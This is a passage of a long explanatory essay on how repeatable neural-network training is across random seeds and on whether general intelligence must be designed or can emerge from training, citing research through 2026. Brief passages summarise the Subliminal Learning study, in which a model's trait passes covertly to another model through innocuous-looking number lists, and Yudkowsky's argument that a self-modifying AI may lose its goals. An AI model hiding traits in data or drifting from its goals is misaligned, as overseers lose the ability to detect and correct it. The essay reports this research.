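Jordan found cases where independence fails. After only four passes through the training data, the networks varied by 0.56 points where the formula predicted 0.22. Fine-tuning was also unstable for the larger of two versions of BERT. Jordan fine-tuned each version 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and estimated that the true quality of the larger model varied by 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller. Dodge's strategy of trying many seeds and keeping the best therefore finds a better model when used on the larger version, but on the smaller it mostly finds a model that happens to suit the validation questions. Equally accurate networks also differed more on images unlike those in training.

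Even where the formula holds, it implies only that the average is stable. Two runs in the imaginary test would disagree on about 500 photographs, as many as each gets wrong. Real networks also tend to disagree at a rate close to their error rate. This hardly matters to a company choosing between training methods, but it matters a great deal to a patient whose scan result depends on which run the hospital bought.

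### Fifty language models and three larger ones

Photographs are a simple case, and pretraining a language model dozens of times is expensive. The most thorough attempt to do so is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It covered five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and added nine new runs to the existing one for each size, changing only the seed. Each run had 143,000 steps, with 154 snapshots saved along the way.

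Accuracy at each size was generally consistent across the ten seeds, and larger models scored higher whatever the seed. Scores began to climb at around step 1,000 at every size. The team also trained small classifiers to find grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people, in the models' internal numbers. This information built up along nearly the same path at all sizes, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. Some of the consistency is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because even the largest models scored at chance on four of the eight tests, and random guessing gives about the same score every time.

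The models agreed much less on individual questions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. Between seeds, κ settled at about 0.5. For questions with four options, all chosen equally often, that means the same answer about 62 times in 100. Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000, when the models knew much less. The team suspects that they had all fallen back on the same wrong default answers.

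Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, had loss spikes during training and finished well below the other eight runs of that size. When the team sorted the snapshots into five stages by simple statistics of the parameters, the healthy runs passed through the stages in order, while the two outliers fell back to earlier ones. The outliers' parameters began to look odd long before their scores dropped. However, the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to forecast a run's final score reliably, which is too late to save much money.

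Two failures in ten is a high rate, but one group of ten runs can't show whether even larger models fail more often. Commercial training is also stable partly because engineers watch for loss spikes and intervene. When the loss spiked in Google's PaLM, the team restarted from a snapshot taken about 100 steps before the spike and skipped some of the data.

A smaller check exists at 3 billion parameters, about seven times the size of the largest PolyPythia. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns better if it first trains on strings of nested brackets. One ordinary training run at this size took about 1,136 GPU-hours, so they repeated only their most important comparison, with three seeds. The three models trained without brackets averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 per cent over ten tests.

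On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, the same three models scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3, a spread of 1.6 points. The spread was wider still on parts of the test. On words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negative or a question nearby, one model got 58.5 per cent and the other two about 66. Averaging over ten tests had cancelled out much of this variation.

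The benefit of the brackets was as repeatable as the average, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across the three runs. On the grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. A team with a single seed would have reached the right conclusion about general ability, but its conclusion about grammar would have depended on which seed it used. Three runs are too few to measure the variation precisely, but they show that the same models can give stable results on one score and unstable results on another.

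### What models learn, and when

If different seeds lead to the same final ability, they might do so by different routes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five seeds of each PolyPythia size through training. Rather than comparing answers, they compared the full probabilities that two models p and q assign to the next token s, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

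KL(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and grows as their predictions differ. It went through four phases during training. Until about step 16, the models had learned almost nothing and gave all tokens nearly the same probability, so their predictions agreed. Between steps 16 and 256, they learned how common each word is, and became much more alike because they were all learning the same word frequencies. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they started to use the surrounding text, each in a different way, and their predictions grew sharply apart. After that, they slowly became more alike again.

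The loss fell throughout, even while the models grew apart, because two models can both get closer to the true probabilities from different sides. Larger models became similar again faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. If the trend continues beyond 410 million parameters, today's large models should agree far more closely than these did, but Fehlauer and colleagues tested nothing larger.

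Convergence also depended on the kind of word. The models' predictions became more alike for common words and for grammatical ones such as "the" and "of". They stayed further apart for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare words they were less alike at the end of training than before it started. Rare words include most names and technical terms, so models that make similar predictions on average can still have quite different factual knowledge.

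The slow reconvergence began at about the time that induction heads formed. An attention head is a part of a language model that uses information from earlier tokens, and an induction head is one that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" comes up again, the induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". Nobody programs induction heads in, but they help a model learn from examples in its prompt.

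Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they could predict when these heads start to form from two hyperparameters. Let B be the batch size, in stretches of text, and C the number of tokens in each stretch. The number of training steps before the heads appear is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the heads appear after about 2,800 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 780 steps at a batch size of 512. Larger batches bring the heads after fewer steps but more tokens, about 407 million at a batch size of 512 compared with 46 million at 16. Model size made no significant difference. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with three seeds each, the timing barely changed.

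Across all their models, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of that correlation is built in, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, and the prediction also contains B and C. The repeats with new seeds are better evidence. They show that an unplanned mechanism can appear at a predictable point in training, provided that the data makes it useful. The heads never formed with stretches of 16 tokens or fewer, which seldom contain a repeated pattern.

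### Whether different networks come to represent the world alike

Minyoung Huh and colleagues went much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. On this view, pictures and text both reflect the same world, so a network that predicts either well enough has to learn what that world is like.

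A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. Huh and colleagues compared networks by which inputs they represent as similar, because two networks' lists may differ in length and order and so can't be compared number by number. They used about a thousand captioned pictures. For a given picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents as most similar, and the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to the picture's own caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those ten pictures. Better language models overlapped more with vision models.

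"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. Many representations are good enough for one task, but far fewer are good enough for a thousand, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer workable representations available. Larger networks are more likely to find one of these. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

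The measured overlap was modest, with a highest score of about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match and chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The representations may also be similar simply because most large models learn from much the same internet data.

Later tests gave mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, which should be impossible unless the two sets of representations have a similar overall shape. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations have not converged. Correcting for this removed most of the measured convergence in overall shape, but the networks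 still matched in which items were close neighbours. This finding is weaker than the original claim, but still surprising for networks that share neither a seed nor a type of data.

Convergence doesn't erase all traces of a model's starting point either. According to *SeedPrints* (2025), an untrained language model already has slight preferences for certain tokens, which depend on its seed, and a statistical test can still detect them after training. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a more consequential trace in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They trained a model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also developed a preference for owls, but generally only if both had started from the same base model. They attribute this to the same small parameter change having the same effect in models that share a starting point. Two models can therefore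 score alike on every test and still respond differently to the same further training.

How much a network's starting parameters affect the result depends on the training method. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varied the scale of an image network's starting parameters, which is a coarser change than a new seed. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting values to 58.6 for the largest, although all the networks had learned their training images almost perfectly. Training for many times longer made no real difference. With a well-tuned method, the gap between starting scales vanished and accuracy was 94.2 per cent. The settings that improved accuracy, such as a higher learning rate and a steady pull of the parameters towards zero, also removed the effect of the starting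 scale. The stability that Jordan measured therefore depends on good training methods, and a poorly tuned method may not produce it.

### How predictable the loss is

The most regular quantity in the whole field is the loss. Jordan's argument suggests one reason: the loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so the differences between runs on single tokens mostly cancel. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that it also falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a widely used version to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

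L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. A and B are constants that depend on the data and the method, and the exponents α and β were about 0.34 and 0.28. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the second term by more than half. Each further reduction of the same size therefore requires a larger increase in parameters than the last.

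Developers use such curves to plan. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. A company would be unlikely to spend so much money on one run if the outcome depended much on the seed.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a longer record, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's code, under the name log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki argues that developers should use log-perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

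The decline was far from steady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and takes about six months at the new one.

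This doesn't refute the scaling laws, which describe what happens when a developer enlarges the model and the data but keeps the method fixed. OpenAI's record plots loss against release dates, and between releases a company can change its method, data and budget at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then benefited within a few months from two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. Whatever the cause, a forecast that extended the 2022–2025 trend would have been badly wrong about 2026.

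The loss also covers only pretraining. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that companies do afterward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

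The pace of improvement in capability scores has also changed suddenly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, compared the trends of two companies on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the companies adopted at different times. If so, the method's effect was fairly repeatable across the two companies, but nobody could have predicted its timing from either company's earlier trend.

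## The case that general intelligence has to be designed

A developer can forecast a language model's loss without knowing how the finished model will work. Some researchers and philosophers have long doubted that anyone could reach general intelligence by training a system without that knowledge. Some of them think builders need a theory of intelligence first, and others think a trained system will always lack something essential to a mind.

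### What the word "emergence" explains

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the popular explanation that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, meaning that it arises from the interaction of many simpler parts. He pointed out that this is true of everything larger than a quark, including a stock market crash, so learning that intelligence is "emergent" doesn't help anyone predict anything new about minds.

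He accepted "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as when chemists say that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms and use quantum electrodynamics to describe those interactions. He tested the adjective "emergent" by deleting it, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence's predictions changed.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a LessWrong post, objects that calling something "emergent" does convey information, because it means the whole has properties its parts lack. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. Applied to a trained model, "emergent" can also mean that nobody wrote the ability in. But neither meaning explains how the ability works, which was Yudkowsky's complaint. Induction heads come closer to his standard, since researchers can describe what they do and Aoyama and colleagues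 could predict when they would form.

The 2007 argument is about explanation, so it gives no reason to think that intelligence needs a designer. A process can exist long before anyone can explain it, as digestion did in animals for hundreds of millions of years.

### Building what nobody understands

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the observer and cannot make a network work better. He said that even if people could build an AI without understanding it, they would have no grounds for expecting it to do good. He compared them to inventors who want to build a flying machine but know only that birds fly, and who need the concept of aerodynamic lift.

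The post lists five plans for getting AI without understanding intelligence:

- running the best neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain
- waiting for the internet to become complex enough
- giving a computer a huge number of common-sense facts
- scanning a brain and copying it neuron by neuron
- evolving an AI with an enormous amount of computing power

Yudkowsky accepted that copying a brain and simulating evolution would both work eventually, although simulating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. One reader objected that he underestimated evolution, because sexual reproduction speeds up the search by a factor that grows with the square root of the genome's length. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth, not on a calculation.

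His claim was therefore weaker than "intelligence has to be designed". He thought that people without insight into intelligence had no right to expect success, and that their work would be slow and miserable. He compared them to alchemists, as Ali Rahimi would nine years later.

The post was a poor forecast of which methods would produce capable systems. The first plan on its list, which Yudkowsky gave no assurance of success, is the closest to what AI companies later did, although they also trained their networks on a vast amount of text. One of his readers did better, expecting a little insight and a great deal of "parameter tweaking that we don't understand", which is a fair description of gradient descent. When LessWrong republished the post in 2012, a commenter on *SEQ RERUN Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* made the general point that people can build things they don't understand,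 and routinely do so in machine learning.

The history of flight supports that comment. The Montgolfier brothers flew a hot-air balloon in 1783 while believing that something in the smoke lifted it. Because of this mistake, they preferred smouldering fuel to a hot, clean fire, which would have worked better, but the balloon still flew.

Yudkowsky's warning about the dangers of building AI without understanding it has held up better than his doubts that the method would work. Nobody can read a language model's workings off its parameters, so its makers can't be sure how it will behave in a situation they never tested. That is a good reason to want more understanding before building something powerful, but it doesn't show that a system nobody understands will be weak.

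### Goals that survive a rewrite

Yudkowsky's concern with outcomes goes back to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which he tried to describe the design of an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. He expected such an AI to improve itself, perhaps far beyond the human level. Any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs would then fail in the long run, so he ruled those out. He also didn't want to freeze the AI's goals. If a later researcher found a better philosophy of friendliness, Yudkowsky's ideal AI would redesign itself to follow it, even if all its programmers had been wrong.

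A simple calculation shows why repeated self-modification could be dangerous. Suppose that an AI rewrites itself 1,000 times, that each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving its goal intact, and that nothing repairs the goal once it has changed. The chance that the original goal survives is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

With a 99 per cent chance per rewrite, it is about 0.00004.

An AI that rewrites itself can preserve its abilities more easily than its goal. If a rewrite makes it worse at planning, its results get worse, and it can go back to the earlier version. A rewrite that changes its goal, however, may not affect its test scores. The AI does have a reason to protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal will usually do less to achieve the present one. But having that reason helps only if the AI can tell which rewrites would change the goal.

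In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky therefore asked for a precise definition of friendliness, a mathematical proof that the AI has this property when it starts, assuming its chips work correctly, and a formal theory of what happens when it modifies itself. He described the work as a kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) research that excludes unstable designs, where AGI means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In the post itself, he recalled persuading a developer that finding the right measure of fitness for an evolutionary algorithm would not be enough.

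Design turned out to have problems of its own. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described one in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Imagine an AI that acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must show in T that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb stands in the way:

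If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Suppose an AI uses a formal system T to prove that actions are safe. If T could prove that all its own safety proofs are correct, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The AI can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker formal system, but the successor must then give its own successor an even weaker one.

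Even if only careful design can keep an AI's goals stable under self-modification, it doesn't follow that capability needs design. Yudkowsky feared that someone would build a powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it friendly. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought this likely. He told Yudkowsky in the same comments that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Both men assumed that an AI could be very capable without anyone having designed its goals to be safe.

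### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, make a much stronger claim: nobody can create machine intelligence by any method based on current mathematics and physics. They begin by rejecting a definition of intelligence from the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ stands for an environment, V for the total reward the agent can expect there, and K for the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. Landgrebe and Smith object that adding up rewards ignores active perception, such as a predator following its prey, and can't represent the erratic rewards that even a fruit fly encounters. They prefer a definition from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in a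 changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

Their main argument contrasts two kinds of system. A machine is a "logic system", which has a fixed set of variables and works in much the same way wherever it is. It is also ergodic, which means that over a long enough period, the time it spends in each region of its possible states is proportional to the region's size. Long observation therefore gives a representative sample of its behaviour. A neural network is also a logic system because, although training sets its parameters, the result is an algorithm.

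Living things, weather and conversations are complex systems. They gain new variables, as when a child learns to swim, and their behaviour changes with the context. They are not ergodic, so no amount of watching children in a playground yields a law of what they will do next. Because a mathematical model needs fixed variables and training needs representative data, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that neither a designed model nor a trained one can cope with a world full of complex systems. They also reject the idea of evolving intelligence in a computer, because nobody knows how to reproduce evolutionary pressure.

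If the argument is sound, it rules out both designed and undesigned intelligence. It is relevant to this dispute because it would refute the view that training alone is enough.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) replies to *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the book-length version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Rapaport notes that "cannot" may mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but mostly give evidence for the first, with phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model". They compare their result to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from assuming that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, only an appeal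 to leading physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible.

Rapaport also denies that an AI needs a perfect model. People deal with complex systems every day using partial knowledge, and a creature that tried to take everything into account could never act. A self-driving car, for example, should be judged by whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not by whether it is provably safe. An AI also doesn't have to copy a brain in detail, since it can do the same things in another way. He compares the book to an argument that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough, which overlooks rockets.

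This seems to me the decisive objection to the claim of impossibility, but it does not support relying on training alone. Rapaport thought that systems like ChatGPT did not really understand language and that researchers would have to combine them with other methods, such as hand-written programs for common sense.

### Driving, conversation and the Riemann hypothesis

Landgrebe and Smith named specific tasks that they predicted machines would fail at, so anyone can now check their predictions. One was driving through dense traffic in San Francisco, where a flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child runs after a ball. They argued that nobody could collect adequate training data for such situations.

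Waymo's cars now carry passengers through San Francisco without a driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week across all its cities. In Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which is the comparison Rapaport asked for. The cars still fail in unusual situations, and California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure. Landgrebe and Smith were right that rare events are hard for machines, but wrong to infer that a machine could not drive well in a city. Engineers planned much of the system around the trained networks, so the cars don't show that design is unnecessary.

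The prediction about conversation failed sooner. Landgrebe and Smith called a machine that could respond spontaneously over a long conversation "unreachable", and ChatGPT appeared about a year later. By 2023 even Rapaport, who denied that it understood anything, conceded that its replies were arguably appropriate to a whole conversation.

They also wrote that trained models do not generalise and can't cope with cases missing from their training data. Mathematics is a good test of this, because nobody can train a model on the proof of an unsolved problem. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). It was written in Lean,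 a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the proof, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was not an isolated success. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that in total from 1992 to 2025.

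Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, so a machine that proves theorems is still working within a logic system. That is a fair defence of their main argument, which concerns open environments and for which driving is a better test. It doesn't defend the claim that trained models fail to generalise. They could also appeal to Brooks's definition, since no robot yet survives and reproduces without human help. But a definition that includes bees and excludes a system able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis is a poor guide to whether general ability can come from training.

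### Doing more with less

A more modest argument accepts that trained models can do a great deal but denies that this amounts to intelligence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, start from the meaning of "emergence" in physics. A system has an emergent property when a description that leaves out most of the small-scale detail still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. This definition gives the word the kind of content that Yudkowsky found missing.

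By this standard, researchers who observe a surprising new ability also have to look inside the model for a simpler structure that produces it. OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, is one candidate because it formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete.

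Krakauer and colleagues then distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. A gifted mathematician is often poor at arithmetic but can explain many things with a few ideas. They also give the example of the inverse square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists use this one idea for gravity, electric force, light and sound. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less". They think that language models do "more with more", because the models acquire ever more abilities by using a great many parameters and a great deal of energy.

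Krakauer and colleagues base part of their case on learning from instruction. In one experiment, monkeys and people learned associations between symbols that depended on a hidden context. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that represented the context. People could also form this pattern within minutes when someone explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown this in a language model. The contrast may be smaller than they suggest, since a written instruction also changes a model's internal activity immediately. However, the new activity need not have the same compact form.

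Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human intelligence would fail their test too. In a 1980 experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and attacking along several roads. In one version, only 3 of 15 found the solution without being told that the story was relevant.

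Experts are not much more flexible. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they did on a surgical simulator, and radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when experimenters changed the rules. Garry Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0 at chess, but only drew 3–3 when they played again soon afterward with both using computers. Kilov infers that much of Kasparov's advantage came from calculating tactics, which the computers did for both players.

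Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large store of specialised patterns, and that it looks general because experts have seen so many cases. If that counts as intelligence in people, an AI made of millions of specialised skills, which he calls an "archipelago of experts", should count too. He accepts that discoveries like the inverse square law are genuine, but suspects that scientists who make several of them may partly be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin twenty times, some will get fifteen or more heads by chance. Kilov puts the number at about ten, but the binomial formula gives about 207, which strengthens his point.

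The tumour experiment also supports the other side. In one version, every participant who was told to use the story as a hint solved the problem. People rarely notice a distant analogy unprompted, but a few words can be enough for them to apply it. Krakauer and colleagues emphasise this ability. Kilov's evidence shows that human experts are narrower than they seem, but not that the general ability to learn a new subject is a collection of narrow skills.

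The mathematics of 2026 makes it harder to describe trained models as mere collections of calculators. In July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable disproved a long-standing claim in algebra, the Jacobian conjecture, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The first version of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, which looks like "more with more", but a version five days later ran to 76,000. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) reports computer checks of both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

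Models still learn far less efficiently than people. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of twenty, while Open-1B was trained on several hundred billion tokens. This gap is the strongest part of the case that Krakauer and colleagues make, but it doesn't show that general intelligence has to be designed. They point out that language models, unlike human brains, never went through evolutionary selection for efficiency. Nobody designed the brain, so a different pressure during training might make models efficient too.

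### A chosen architecture

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since the 1990s, argues for design. His *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who object that modern AI is grown, not crafted. Goertzel thinks that larger language models will not become AGI because they lack the right cognitive architecture, meaning the way a mind's parts fit together. His team is building Hyperon, a system with a different architecture, and aims to give it self-understanding, deep reflection and moral agency. He expects some combination of technologies to produce AGI by around 2029.

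Goertzel also argues for design because of its effect on a system's values. He agrees with pessimists about AI that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people, but says that nobody will pick one at random. Developers will start with some version of human values and give the system a purpose that serves at least some people. They can also choose its architecture, owners and first uses. He thinks this improves the odds of safety compared with training a system for a narrow goal such as predicting the next token, though he doesn't claim that it guarantees safety.

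Goertzel's claim about capability is hard to test, because he doesn't name a task that a language model will fail for lack of the right architecture. His own evidence about values partly favours training. He cites developers' ability to influence how language models behave through training as a sign that AI systems can learn values. If so, a specially designed architecture may help, but he hasn't shown that it is necessary. People choose a language model's architecture too, but training determines what each layer contributes to the model's abilities. Goertzel wants developers to plan more of that themselves.

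## The case that search without a designer is enough

Nobody designed the human brain, the one system that everybody agrees is generally intelligent. People who expect general intelligence to come from search alone usually cite this example first. Sceptics reply that general intelligence may have evolved on Earth through extreme luck, that evolution involved far more trials than any computer could run, and that training a neural network is a different kind of process.

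### The argument from evolution

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the idea that machines will overtake people, gives the argument in roughly this form:

1. Evolution produced intelligence at the human level.
2. If evolution did that, people can build AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something stops them, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A disaster could stop people from building it, or they could decide not to. He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to get the same result much faster.

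Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have needed supernatural help, a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or enormous luck. He therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in such help or luck has to reject the first. He finds the amended premise plausible, but he doesn't offer a way to measure the luck.

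The argument does not imply that AI has to evolve. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it with fixed wings and engines. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success suggests that the problem isn't terribly hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the other, engineers rerun evolution inside a computer. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

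### Whether evolution was lucky

People can't check that assumption just by noticing that they evolved. Even if intelligence appeared on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000, any civilisation that studied its own past would find that evolution had produced it, because planets where intelligence never evolved would have no observers. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

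Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if they were a random member of a reference class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely at the start. Under Easy, intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten, and under Hard, it evolves on one in ten billion. If the universe has a trillion suitable planets and all civilisations are the same size, Easy predicts about 100 billion civilisations and Hard predicts about 100.

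With SSA, what matters is the share of observers who find that intelligence evolved on their planet. It is 100 per cent on both hypotheses, so the odds stay where they were:

Easy : Hard = 1 × 1 : 1 × 1 = 1 : 1

With SIA, each hypothesis is weighted by its number of observers:

Easy : Hard = 100,000,000,000 : 100 = 1,000,000,000 : 1

An astronomer from outside the universe who picked a suitable planet at random and found intelligence on it would also arrive at odds of a billion to one. The self-indication assumption (SIA) in effect restores the reasoning that the selection effect seemed to rule out.

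The SSA result depends on the universe being large. If the universe had only 1,000 suitable planets, the chance of any civilisation existing under Hard would be about one in ten million, and the existence of even one would be strong evidence against Hard.

SIA seems to support the evolutionary argument, but it leads to very strong conclusions from very little evidence. If other evidence favoured Hard by a million to one, someone using SIA would still prefer Easy by a thousand to one, without any fossil evidence for it. Shulman and Bostrom mention the stranger consequence that, under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of people like themselves must become certain of it.

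A real calculation would also have to account for the fact that nobody has seen any aliens. If intelligence arose on one planet in ten, an older civilisation might have reached Earth before people evolved. Someone using SIA tends to conclude that civilisations are common but rarely spread through space, perhaps because travel between stars is impractical or because they destroy themselves first.

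### Octopuses and crows

People who reject SIA have to look at what evolution did on Earth, particularly at events that weren't necessary for people to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers, and the two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. Finding echolocation on Earth then makes the second 100 times as likely as the first. The selection effect doesn't distort this evidence, because people could have evolved on a planet without echolocation.

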